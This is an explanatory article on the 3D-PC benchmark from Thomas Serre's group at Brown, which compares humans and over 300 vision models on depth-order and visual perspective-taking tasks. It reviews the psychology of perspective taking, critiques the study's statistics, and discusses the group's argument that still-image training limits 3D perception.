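# Thomas Serre's group on visual perspective taking in humans and vision models

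## What is visual perspective taking, and how does the 3D-PC test it?

Visual perspective taking (VPT) is the ability to judge what is visible, or how things look, from a viewpoint other than one's own. A diner uses it to judge whether someone across the table can see the salt before asking them to pass it, since a menu might block their view. A driver uses it to work out another driver's blind spots. Both examples appear in *It's Not You, It's Me* (Samuel et al., 2022), a review of how people differ in the skill.

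Psychologists have studied VPT since the mid-twentieth century, at first in children. In 2024 a group based mainly at Brown University released the 3D-PC ("3D perception challenge"), which tests people and computer vision models on the same kind of problem. Its three tasks use realistic pictures of everyday scenes. One is to judge which of two objects is closer to the observer. The other two are to judge whether one object could "see" the other.

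Thomas Serre, the senior author, is a professor of cognitive and psychological sciences and of computer science at Brown University. His staff profile, *Thomas R Serre*, lists brain-inspired models and comparisons of human and machine vision among his subjects. Drew Linsley, one of three joint first authors, did postdoctoral research with Serre and is now an assistant professor (research) at Brown.

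### Level 1 and Level 2

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder devised the best-known test of visual perspective taking, the three mountains task, in the 1940s. A child sat in front of a model of three mountains while a researcher placed a doll at other points around it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Three Mountain Task*, the child had to rebuild the display as the doll would see it, pick out the doll's view from a set of pictures, and find the doll's position from a picture. According to *Picturing perspectives* (Frick, Möhring and Newcombe, 2014), children made many errors up to the age of 9 or 10, often by choosing their own view instead of the doll's.

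Later work by John Flavell and others divided perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether another viewer can see an object. A typical test uses a card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* notes that children as young as three who see the cat can report that an adult facing them sees the dog. Level 2 is judging how the object or scene looks to that viewer. In the classic example, described in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, a drawing of a turtle lies flat on a table between a child and an experimenter. Both see the turtle, but it appears to be standing on its feet to one and lying on its back to the other. Children cannot work out how it looks to the experimenter until they are about four.

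Frick and her co-authors found that children had much more trouble with Level 2 problems than with Level 1. They showed children aged four to eight a toy photographer beside some objects and asked which of four pictures the photographer could have taken. In three easy trials at the start, the four pictures showed entirely different objects, so a child needed only to follow the photographer's line of sight. All but two of the 82 children passed. The main trials showed the same objects from different sides, a Level 2 problem. Guessing would give 25% correct. Four-year-olds scored 35%, seven-year-olds 51%, and eight-year-olds 76%.

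The 3D-PC tests Level 1 perspective taking. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose this version as the one most likely to suit current models. Following Piaget, they introduce it as something children can do before the age of 10. That age fits the three mountains task, but Frick and colleagues review evidence that Level 1 ability appears in infancy, so the 3D-PC tests models on a problem that very young children can already solve in simple form.

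### How people judge what someone else can see

There are at least two ways to judge whether another person can see an object. One is to imagine standing in that person's place and inspect the imagined view. The other is to picture a line from the person's eyes to the object and check whether anything interrupts it. In 2006, Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks, psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, separated these processes by timing people's answers. They showed students photographs of a table with objects and small barriers on it and a doll at the edge. In one task, the students judged whether the doll could see a certain object, and in the other, whether the object lay to the doll's left.

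If people imagine themselves in the doll's position, they should answer more slowly as the angle between themselves and the doll grows, because they have further to rotate mentally. If they trace a line, the angle should matter little, but a longer line should take longer. Left-or-right judgements slowed as the angle grew. In one condition of the fourth experiment, average response times rose from about 750 milliseconds when the two viewpoints were aligned to about 980 when they were opposite each other. Visibility judgements did not slow steadily with the angle, but they did slow with distance, by 64 milliseconds in the second experiment for objects on the far side of the table.

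Michelon and Zacks had to refine their experiments before the results were clear. In the first experiment, 11 of 24 students said they had tried to memorise what the doll could see from each position, so the next one varied the number of barriers, and only 3 of 24 reported doing so. Distance also slowed the left-or-right judgements at first, but the effect fell short of statistical significance once the fourth experiment controlled how far each object lay from the doll's midline. The pattern also held when a yellow asterisk replaced the doll. People do not seem to need a viewer with a face to trace its line of sight, so it is reasonable for the 3D-PC to use a camera.

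Researchers disagree more about how people judge what something looks like to someone else. On one account, perceptual simulation, people form something like a picture of the other person's view and use it as if they were seeing it themselves. *Perspective taking as virtual navigation* defends this account and treats VPT as a general spatial skill for calculating how a scene would look from another position.

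Samuel, Hagspiel and colleagues (2021), in *Visual perspective-taking and image-like representations*, tested the account in eleven online experiments. Most participants saw a photograph of a person standing to one side of two equally long lines on a wall. The nearer line took up more of that person's field of view, so participants who had generated a picture of the view should have rated it longer. In the first experiment, 47% rated the nearer line longer and 47% rated the farther line longer. Participants might have been answering from what the person knew about the lines, so another version asked how long the lines would appear in a photo the person was taking. This time 51% rated the nearer line longer and 39% the farther line, which was still not a reliable difference. Yet when participants looked at a photograph taken from that position, 82% rated the nearer line longer.

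A defender of simulation could reply that human vision corrects for distance, so a faithful simulation would make the lines look equal. Samuel and colleagues answer that a camera makes no such correction, and that only a minority of participants rated the lines equal. The camera argument is stronger, because about half the participants in their second experiment did rate them equal. They also accept that some people may simulate some of the time. Their objection concerns Level 2. For a simple visibility question, they count the mental line among the methods that need no image, and a model taking the 3D-PC would not need an image either. It would have to work out where the camera, the ball and any obstacle are in three dimensions, and whether the obstacle blocks the line from the camera to the ball.

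### Building the scenes

The models are deep neural networks (DNNs), programs with many layers of simple numerical units, where each layer recombines the output of the one before. A DNN learns from examples by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between units, until its answers are correct. Most of the DNNs in this study had learned from still images, many of them by naming the object in a photograph. Earlier research had found that such networks also learn about depth and the shape of surfaces without being trained to. To test whether this information is enough for VPT, Linsley and colleagues needed thousands of realistic pictures with exact answers.

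They began with Common Objects in 3D (Co3D), a public collection of videos of everyday objects filmed from many sides. They made three-dimensional copies of the scenes in 30 of these videos, covering ten categories of object, with a technique that Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. The technique represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs (the "Gaussians"), each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw the scene from a given viewpoint, the program projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. For example, if the nearest blob at a pixel is 60% opaque and the one behind it is fully opaque, the first supplies 60% of the pixel's colour and the second supplies 40%. The program compares the drawing with the real video frame from the same viewpoint, adjusts the blobs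 to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many frames. Once the blobs fit the video, the program can also draw the scene from viewpoints that aren't in the video.

The group then loaded the scenes into Unity, a video game engine, and added a green camera and a red ball to each. They created ten settings per scene, five in which the camera can see the ball and five in which it cannot. A virtual observer moved along a smooth path close to that of the original video, and the software rendered 50 pictures along the way. Unity stores the objects' positions, so it supplied the correct answers to both questions without human labellers. The group discarded pictures in which the camera and ball were not visible.

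| Task | Question | Training images | Test images | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | Which is closer to the observer, the green camera or the red ball? | 4,787, from 20 scenes | 94, from 10 other scenes | 10 |
| VPT-basic | Can the green camera see the red ball? | 7,480, from the same 20 scenes | The same 94 | 20 |
| VPT-Strategy | The same question, as camera and ball move past an obstacle | None | 100, from 10 further scenes | 3 |

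Depth order has fewer training pictures because the group removed those in which the two objects were about equally far from the observer. These were the hardest depth problems, and the paper doesn't mention removing similarly borderline pictures for VPT-basic. The test set has only 94 pictures, so each is worth just over one percentage point, and someone guessing on every picture would score between roughly 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty.

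The 3D-PC uses the same pictures for both questions, so the lighting, background and object sizes are identical. With separate sets of pictures, a model might do worse on perspective merely because those pictures were more cluttered or showed smaller objects. The group also balanced the answers so that knowing which object is closer gives no clue to whether the camera can see the ball. According to the group, most earlier tests of three-dimensional vision in machines lacked this control.

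The order in depth can flip as the observer moves along the path, but the VPT answer is the same in every picture of one setting, because whether the ball is visible from the camera doesn't depend on where the observer is. The 7,480 pictures therefore show about 200 distinct perspective problems from many angles, since there are twenty training scenes with ten settings each. A network with millions of weights could learn a lot about 200 arrangements without learning the geometry behind them.

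### What VPT-Strategy varies

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of solution a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on the training images without the ability the task is meant to test. For example, if the ball looked larger in most of the training images where the camera could see it, a model could use the shortcut of answering yes whenever the ball looks large.

VPT-Strategy is designed to expose such rules. The observer's viewpoint and an object in the middle of the scene stay fixed. The green camera and red ball move together from one side of the picture to the other, at a constant angle to each other, passing the central object on the way. The camera's view of the ball is first clear, then blocked, then clear again. *Visual perspective taking in humans and machines*, the project page by Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024), uses an earlier name for the task, "VPT-perturbation".

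A small example, with numbers that do not come from the paper, shows the geometry. Seen from above, the camera is at (0, 0) and faces the ball at (4, 0). A round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at (2, d), so its centre is |d| from the straight line of sight between camera and ball. When |d| is below 0.5, the obstacle blocks that line and hides the ball.

| d | Distance from obstacle's centre to line of sight | Can the camera see the ball? |
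|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| −0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

Moving the obstacle past the camera and ball is equivalent to moving the pair past a fixed obstacle, as VPT-Strategy does. The camera and ball are 4 units apart in every row, so a rule based only on that distance gives the same answer three times and gets at least one wrong. A rule with a single cut-off, such as "yes if the pair is to the left of this point", also fails because its answer can change only once, while the correct answer changes twice.

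A shortcut such as "answer no when the pair is near the middle of the picture" would still get all three rows right, because the obstacle is in the middle. A model could easily learn that rule from VPT-Strategy pictures, so it matters that no model was trained on them. Each model had to use whatever rule it had learned from VPT-basic.

The task also cannot distinguish between the two human methods that Michelon and Zacks compared. A person who imagines standing at the camera will also answer yes, no, yes. Linsley and colleagues write in one place that people take the camera's perspective and in others that they estimate its line of sight, as though these were the same. High accuracy on VPT-Strategy is compatible with either method, and researchers would need response times to tell them apart.

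### How people and models took the test

The group recruited 33 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person did only one task, so the human scores on depth order and VPT-basic come from different people. The appendix lists 30 participants, and its total cost of $195 matches 30 payments of $5 plus a 30% fee. The missing three may be the VPT-Strategy group, though the group does not explain the difference. Either way, three people are very few to represent human performance on VPT-Strategy, the task most important to the argument about strategy.

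Participants read instructions and practised on 20 pictures from the models' training set, with feedback after each answer. They got no feedback during the test. A cross appeared for one second to fix their gaze, then the picture appeared for three seconds, and they answered with the left or right arrow key. The pictures were 256 by 256 pixels.

Of the 327 models, 317 came from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of vision networks ranging from AlexNet (2012) to large recent designs. The group added six widely used general-purpose or depth-estimating networks, three vision-language models (VLMs) and the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0.

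The 323 ordinary vision networks do not accept questions as input, so the group used linear probes. The layer just before a network's output represents each picture as a list of numbers called features. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network. If a probe succeeds on new pictures, the network's features contain the needed information in a form that a linear probe can use. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information might be in an earlier layer or in a more complex form.

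The group also fine-tuned the 317 library models, training each model's own weights further on the task, to test whether a network can learn the task when its features are free to change. Fine-tuning took between 3 and 24 hours per model, compared with about 20 minutes for a probe. In both procedures, the group held back a random tenth of the training pictures to decide which version of the model to keep. Those pictures came from the same scenes as the rest, so they could show whether a model had learned the training scenes but not whether its rule would work in new ones.

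A VLM takes images and text as input and outputs text. The group tested GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. Each query contained 20 training pictures with their correct answers, followed by one test picture, so the VLMs got as many examples as the people had. In the prompt, the group described the green camera as a "green 3D arrow" and asked whether a human looking from it, in the direction it pointed, could see the red ball. They ran each model at eight settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, and averaged the three best runs, which they acknowledge favours the VLMs. They also tried prompts that included a worked chain of reasoning about what might block the view.

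Stable Diffusion generates images from captions rather than answering questions, so the group wrote a caption for each possible answer, for instance that the red ball is or is not visible from the green arrow's perspective. They then added noise to a test image, checked which caption helped the model predict that noise better, and counted that caption as the model's answer. They tried several wordings and kept the ones that scored highest.

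## What did people and vision models score?

People answered 74.73% of the depth-order questions and 86.82% of the VPT-basic questions correctly. Guessing would give about 50%. Linsley and colleagues checked these averages with randomisation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the correct answers among the pictures to see what scores chance would produce. Both averages were well above the shuffled scores (p < 0.001). People did significantly better on perspective than on depth, whereas the models did much better on depth.

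| Task | People | Models with linear probes | VLMs | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order | 74.73% | 15 within the human range, 3 above people | Plotted, no figures given | 97% above people |
| VPT-basic | 86.82% | Best: 53.82% | 50% to 52% | 4 reached human accuracy |
| VPT-Strategy | 87% | No score given | Not tested | Best: 66% |

People got about one picture in eight wrong on VPT-basic, though Linsley and colleagues call them "nearly perfect" at it in their abstract. The three-second display and pictures in which the ball is only just hidden may explain some of these errors. On depth order, people missed a quarter of the pictures, so a model can match their accuracy and still get a quarter wrong.

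### Scores with the networks unchanged

With linear probes or prompts, 15 models scored within one standard error of the human average on depth order, and three outperformed people. That is about 5% of the 327 models. According to the abstract, nearly all models "approached or exceeded" human accuracy, but most did not exceed it.

The best model on VPT-basic, a BEiT network trained on ImageNet-21k (a very large collection of labelled photographs), scored 33 points below people. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro Vision each scored 52%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 50%. On 94 pictures, 52% is 49 correct answers, two more than half.

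The BEiT's 53.82% is lower than the top score that luck alone should produce. A model that guesses on 94 pictures has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 94), or 5.2 percentage points, so the best of some 320 models guessing independently should score about 65%. Perhaps many probes gave the same answer to nearly every picture, which would keep their scores close to 50%. The group may also have averaged several runs, because a single run cannot produce 53.82%. With 94 pictures, 50 correct answers make 53.19% and 51 make 54.26%. Either way, the probes extracted no useful information about perspective.

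The evidence on the VLMs is weaker. Linsley and colleagues write that models were very accurate on depth order after probing or prompting, but they give no figures for the VLMs. Azad, Jain and colleagues (2025) show cases in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, misjudged depth in pictures of simple shapes, in *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models*. *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision* (2024) reports that VLMs generally did poorly on three-dimensional tasks. A VLM that fails VPT-basic might therefore be failing at depth as well as at perspective.

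Step-by-step prompting left the VLMs at chance, but the group's worked example was a poor guide to the task. Its reasoning was roughly that a suitcase might be in the way of someone looking along the arrow, but doesn't block the view because the ball is above it. This leaves out the arrow's height. A suitcase can still hide a ball above it from a viewer who is low and close behind the suitcase. A VLM that copied the example would judge by where the ball is, without checking the line from the arrow to the ball.

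The wording may also have hurt the VLMs. A VLM told to look for a "green 3D arrow" could mistake which way the camera faces, whereas people watched an example video and then chose between answers about a "green arrow/camera". Wording is unlikely to explain the whole failure, though, because *Beyond Recognition* (2025) used a toy human figure instead of an arrow and also found that VLMs, including GPT-4 Turbo, were weak at perspective taking.

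### An earlier test with a higher top score

*Walk a mile in my shoes!* (Zhou, Linsley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier short conference paper from the group, used a slightly different test, with 110 pictures instead of 94. People averaged 86% on perspective, almost the same as in the later paper, but the best model scored 66%, also without fine-tuning.

Because more than 300 models were tested, a score of 66% could be due to chance. If they all guessed independently on 110 pictures, at least one would score that high about one time in eight. The conference paper also does not make clear whether the test pictures came from scenes outside the training set. If they came from training scenes, a probe could have gained a few points by recognising them. The later paper used separate scenes for training and testing, so its lower scores are more trustworthy. In both versions, people outscored the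 best model by at least 20 points.

The human averages in the later paper seem to come from the older set of 110 pictures rather than the newer set of 94. Ten people judging 94 pictures give 940 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 940 rounds to 74.73%. With 110 pictures there are 1,100 answers, and 822 correct ones make 74.73%. The VPT-basic average fits the same pattern, since 1,910 correct out of 2,200 makes 86.82% and no whole number out of 1,880 does. Unanswered questions could also explain the mismatch. If they don't, people and models did not see exactly the same pictures, although the group says they did. Even so, 16 extra pictures could hardly account for a 33-point gap.

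### The link with object recognition

Among the 317 library models, those better at naming objects in ImageNet photographs also tended to be better at depth order. The correlation was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for VPT-basic was significantly weaker, at 0.34. Linsley and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy as a stand-in for a model's scale, and infer that networks learn depth cues while learning to recognise objects. They add that more work is needed to show that one causes the other.

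The strength of the depth correlation is uncertain. On the earlier pictures, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26, and the group does not explain the increase. Many of the models are also related, since 36 are versions of one design (the Vision Transformer) and 26 of another (ResNet). Related models tend to succeed and fail together, so a significance test that counts each one separately will exaggerate the evidence. On VPT-basic, models that were better at object recognition tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.34), but this has little practical meaning because even the best model scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

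### Scores after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, about 307 of the 317 models beat people on the depth task. The models had trained on thousands of labelled pictures, while people had practised on 20, so this result mainly shows that networks can learn the task. Four models reached human accuracy on VPT-basic. Linsley and colleagues write in the abstract that fine-tuning brought the models "close to human performance", which is generous given that about 99% of them remained below it.

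The group also checked whether models and people got the same pictures wrong, using a measure called Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. For example, a person who is right 87% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time would agree on about 72% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, κ is about 0.5.

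The paper's accounts of the result conflict. According to the main text, nearly all fine-tuned models resembled people in their errors on depth order, but only "a handful" did on VPT-basic. According to an appendix passage about VPT-basic, nearly all did. The discrepancy matters because a model that shares people's errors is more likely to share their method, and the group's next experiment was meant to show that the methods differ.

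### The drop on VPT-Strategy

People scored 87% on VPT-Strategy, in which the camera and ball move past an obstacle. The best fine-tuned model, a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, scored 66%.

Linsley and colleagues describe this as a drop "back to chance". With 100 pictures, the standard error for a guessing model is 5 points, so 66% is about three standard errors above chance. A single guessing model chosen in advance would score that high less than once in a thousand tries. But the Swin Transformer was the best of many models tested, and if all 317 fine-tuned models took the test and guessed independently, at least one would reach 66% about a quarter of the time.

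Two features of the study complicate this estimate. The 100 pictures come from only ten scenes, and a model that misjudges one picture of a scene will probably misjudge others, which makes lucky high scores more common. But many of the 317 models are closely related, which reduces the number of independent chances for a lucky score. The best model's result is compatible with chance, but it could also reflect a modest real ability.

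Chance may not be 50% here. Linsley and colleagues do not report how many of the pictures have a clear view. If 60% did, a model that always answered yes would score 60%. Serre Lab has released the data for all three tasks, so other researchers could count the pictures with a clear view.

Three people took VPT-Strategy and gave 300 answers in total. That is enough to show that people can do the task, but not how well people in general would do. In the data documentation attached to another version of the paper, Linsley and colleagues mention testing "several subjects" in person. If those were the VPT-Strategy participants, they may have worked under different conditions from the people recruited online.

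The VPT-Strategy pictures also differ from the training pictures. They show new scenes, and the camera and ball pass through positions that may have been rare in training. A network might do badly because the pictures are unfamiliar, whatever rule it learned. Serre's group argues against this explanation by pointing out that people coped with the same change. The participants' practice pictures also came from the VPT-basic training set, yet they scored as well on VPT-Strategy as other people did on VPT-basic. This is good evidence that the new pictures are not inherently harder, but weaker evidence about the models, because 20 practice pictures are too few to make a person dependent on one kind of scene, while thousands can make a network dependent on it.

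The group could have tested whether unfamiliar pictures or shortcuts explained the low scores by asking the models fine-tuned on depth order to judge depth in the VPT-Strategy pictures. If depth accuracy had stayed high while perspective accuracy fell, unfamiliarity would have been a poor explanation. The four models that matched people on VPT-basic also deserve more attention than the other 313, because a model that never fully learned VPT-basic would be expected to struggle on VPT-Strategy too, which makes its low score weak evidence of shortcuts.

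Models also lose accuracy under changed geometry on tests other than the 3D-PC. *Towards Foundation Models for 3D Vision* reports that specialised 3D vision models were accurate on ordinary pictures but failed when the geometry changed, while people remained reliable.

### From attribution maps to a shortcut

The group made attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a model's decision. Their method, called smooth gradients, calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It repeats the calculation on copies of the image with random noise added and averages the results, which removes stray specks from the map.

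The group then measured how well each map fitted the camera and the ball, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the set of pixels marked as important, B is the set of pixels that the two objects occupy, and the bars mean "number of pixels in". If the map marks 300 pixels, the objects cover 200, and 150 belong to both, the coefficient is 2 × 150 / (300 + 200) = 0.6. The coefficient ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

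Models that were more accurate on VPT-basic had maps that fitted the two objects more closely. The models locate the right objects, but they scored low on VPT-Strategy because they give wrong answers when those objects move past an obstacle. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the models must rely on features such as the objects' size and position instead of estimating the line of sight.

The maps alone give this conclusion only modest support, because a model that traced the line of sight would also need to find the camera and the ball. It would differ in using the obstacle between them, which the group did not measure separately. The coefficient provides some indirect evidence, since marking the obstacle would enlarge A and lower the coefficient. A rising coefficient therefore suggests that the more accurate models gave less weight to everything else in the picture, including any obstacles.

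The experiment does not isolate the effect of size or position. To test size, the group could have enlarged the ball while keeping it equally visible from the camera, and checked whether the models changed their answers. The group acknowledges that it could not establish exactly how the models use object features. It also acknowledges that people and models may have judged depth order using different cues: relative size, one object partly covering another, or lighting and shadows.

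### Did the models lack the ability?

A low score doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does in a particular test. For example, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, but their clumsiness hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. Firestone recommends checking for such obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks a human ability, by giving people and machines similar limits or by adapting the task to each.

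The 3D-PC makes a reasonably fair comparison between people and models. People saw small pictures for three seconds, so they had no obvious visual advantage, and both groups chose between two answers. A linear probe can miss information that a network holds. Fine-tuning removes that obstacle, but most fine-tuned models still scored below people on VPT-basic.

Firestone also cites a study from Serre's own group as a case where failure did reflect a missing ability. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Serre trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple and no other obstacle was apparent, so Firestone concludes that those networks lacked the ability.

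The case against the 3D-PC models is less complete. They were trained on only about 200 arrangements, and a few of them reached human accuracy on VPT-basic. Another of Firestone's examples may fit them better. Networks trained on ordinary photographs often classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely on texture more than shape. When researchers trained them on pictures where texture didn't help, the networks began to use shape. VPT-basic may likewise have let models succeed without tracing a line of sight, and the group did not train any model on pictures designed to prevent this.

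## How do Serre and his co-authors explain the gap?

Linsley and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the models learned. They think the networks pick up cues to depth order as a by-product of learning to recognise objects, and suggest that this happens because the cues help a network separate an object from its background.

Serre and his co-authors next argue that these cues are not enough for perspective taking, since models that could judge depth order scored near chance on VPT-basic. An example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how perspective taking differs from judging depth order. In a view from above, an observer at (0, 0) looks along the y-axis towards a camera at (−1, 4) and a ball at (1, 5). A post of radius 0.2 at (0, 4.5) is centred on the line between the camera and the ball, so it hides the ball from the camera. If the post moves to (0, 4.1), its centre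 is 0.36 from the line and the camera can see the ball. In both scenes the order in depth along the y-axis is camera, post, ball, so depth order alone does not determine whether the camera can see the ball.

The probe results don't show that the networks failed to encode the distances, however. The answer changes twice as the post crosses the line, so a linear probe, which has a single cut-off, could fail even if the network's features gave the exact position of every object. Two of the networks, Depth Anything and MiDaS, had been trained to estimate depth but did no better than the rest. Perhaps the models encoded roughly where things were, but their training had never required them to work out what lay between those things.

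The group concludes from the failure on perspective that training mainly on still images "may be poorly suited" to robust three-dimensional perception. Many different scenes could produce the same flat image, so any visual system must rely on assumptions to recover the real one. The group says people's assumptions are either innate or come from experience, especially of seeing and touching things. A network trained on photographs has no body and cannot walk around an object or pick it up. Linsley and colleagues made the same argument in the first version of the paper, in June 2024.

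The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The library networks learned from still images in both their original training and fine-tuning. Without a matched network that had learned from video or by exploring a scene, the group could not tell whether still images were the problem. The networks also differed in architecture, training data and training objective (the quantity a network learns to improve) all at once. In their abstract, the authors go further than in their discussion and also call today's architectures ill-suited, but they did not isolate architecture either. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) offers some outside support for the still-image argument. Its networks, trained on several views of a scene, matched people at judging three-dimensional shape, which is a different task from perspective taking.

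### Scale and development

In their 2024 conference paper, Zhou and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that scaling up existing methods, the source of most progress in deep learning, is "insufficient" for perspective taking. They inferred that today's leading models lack some part of the biological development behind VPT.

Low scores alone cannot show that differences in development cause the gap, because people also differ from the models in their bodies, the wiring of their brains and their evolutionary history. In a February talk at MIT, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025) said that children acquire Level 1 perspective taking at about one year old. Either a year of looking at and handling things is enough to learn it, or part of the ability is innate. If part of it is innate, more lifelike training data might not be enough,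 and researchers might have to build some of the structure into the network.

The group's own results also cast some doubt on the claim about scale. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did slightly better on VPT-basic, and Linsley and colleagues found a stronger relationship after fine-tuning. In his talk, Serre acknowledged the positive trend but called it relatively weak. The fine-tuned networks did badly on VPT-Strategy, so they may only have learned better shortcuts. ImageNet accuracy is also a rough measure of scale, because it depends on a network's design and training as well as its size. The results support the narrower claim that the models available in 2024 had not acquired VPT through scale, but they cannot rule out that larger models would.

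### The wider case against relying on better AI

The group had offered a similar explanation before the 3D-PC. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) responded to critics who consider DNNs poor models of biological vision. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) make the case most fully in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a review with new analyses of how closely networks resemble primate vision.

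Part of their evidence comes from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Researchers record the neurons while a monkey looks at pictures, fit a formula that predicts the neurons' responses from the activity of a network's units, and test it on separate recordings. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses better, and the best explained about half of the variation. Above 70%, the predictions got worse as recognition improved. This trend describes the best predictors at each level of accuracy, not every network.

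A second set of recordings showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects more accurately than people, matched the neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network. The authors looked for design choices that might explain the differences between the more accurate networks, but the number of layers, the number of parameters, the variety of training data and the type of architecture did not explain them. The decline is therefore good evidence that greater accuracy no longer brings closer resemblance to the brain, but it does not identify the cause.

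The review also compares the parts of a picture that people and networks use. In an online game called ClickMe, a player sees a photograph and its label, and paints over the parts that would best help a "student", usually a computer program, recognise the object. The group averages many players' choices into a map of what people find informative, and compares it with a network's attribution map for the same photograph. As networks became more accurate, their agreement with the human maps rose at first and then fell. The closest match was a network trained to resist images altered to fool it, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks made more use of backgrounds and other details that people ignore, such as watermarks.

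These findings concern object recognition, so they bear on perspective taking only by analogy. In the review, the networks that recognised objects most accurately became less like primates, whereas in the 3D-PC, networks that were better at recognising objects did slightly better at perspective taking. Both results can hold, because a network can get more answers right while using a less human method. In the review, Linsley and colleagues cite the 3D-PC both as a case where networks predict human judgements and as a case where they fail at something people find trivial.

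Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, extend the argument to large models of brain activity and behaviour. They give the example of models trained on simulated planetary orbits, which predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, suggesting that they had not learned Newton's laws. This failure resembles the drop from VPT-basic to VPT-Strategy. Serre and Pavlick argue that scaling can keep improving predictions without reproducing the brain's mechanisms, because those mechanisms arose under evolutionary and developmental constraints that did not shape the models.

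### Changing the training

Serre blames training rather than architecture, mainly because of results from a method called harmonization. The method trains a network to name objects, penalizing it for wrong answers and for attribution maps that differ from the ClickMe map. In the group's experiments, harmonized networks used more human-like features and better predicted the activity of monkey neurons, although they had never trained on neural data. Their ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The method worked on older convolutional networks and on transformers, the design behind most recent AI systems, so Serre concludes that the misalignment probably has little to do with architecture.

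That inference is reasonable for object recognition but much weaker for perspective taking, because a network can learn which parts of a dog people look at without learning to trace a line past an obstacle. Serre did not give a 3D-PC score for a harmonized network in the talk.

Harmonization also forces human-like features on a network, whereas the group wants to find out what experience would produce them naturally. In the review, Linsley and colleagues propose replacing unrelated photographs with continuous scenes that resemble what an infant sees, such as an object from changing viewpoints. Gaussian splatting, which the group used to build the 3D-PC, could generate many such scenes. The researchers also want models to interact with their surroundings and to have new training objectives suited to this kind of experience. Earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results, but Linsley and colleagues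 suspect that far more data would help. Their proposal therefore also depends on scale, although they object to scaling up on internet images.

Serre's February talk included an early test of learning from video. His group took a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on videos of everyday objects. One version learned to predict the next frame, and its attribution maps moved closer to people's. Versions that learned to fill in missing patches scattered through the video showed little or no such improvement. On the 3D-PC, however, the next-frame approach ranked in the middle on depth order and did "slightly better in comparison but not great" on perspective.

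This is closer to a direct test of the still-image explanation than the 3D-PC paper, and it supports that explanation only weakly. Serre gave no exact scores and described the video results as very preliminary. They came from one architecture and a video collection with only about 60 kinds of object, so a larger experiment might turn out differently. But if still images were the whole problem, even a modest amount of video might have helped more.

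Serre suspects that watching is too passive. Judging depth order is egocentric (it concerns distances from the observer), while VPT requires switching to another position in the scene. He suggests that a network may need to act in a scene, or at least imagine how it would look with different obstacles, but calls this "still hypothesis". He returned to the idea in an August summer-school lecture, *Vision beyond ImageNet* (Serre, 2025), where he said he was optimistic about active vision and about training networks to predict how an object looks from other viewpoints. He presented no data on embodiment and did not discuss the perspective-taking task.

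Predicting other viewpoints does not obviously fit Level 1, because Michelon and Zacks found that people judge visibility by tracing a line of sight, apparently without imagining the other view. Serre's proposal could still work if learning to predict views taught a network where objects are in three dimensions, which it would also need to know to trace a line. Testing this will be expensive. In August, Serre said that $300,000 of computing credits had allowed his group to test five models, but not to train them fully.

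### Architecture and feedback

Serre still sees a role for new architectures. He named them in the title of his February talk, alongside new "data diets" and training algorithms, and said in it that transformers are not "the ultimate neural architecture" for either AI or neuroscience. He skipped most of his material on architectures for lack of time. In the talk's abstract, he recommends recurrent circuits, in which signals loop back through a network, especially for visual reasoning that goes beyond naming objects. Perspective taking arguably does go beyond naming objects, so his argument from harmonization, which concerns only that task, does not rule out that architecture matters here.

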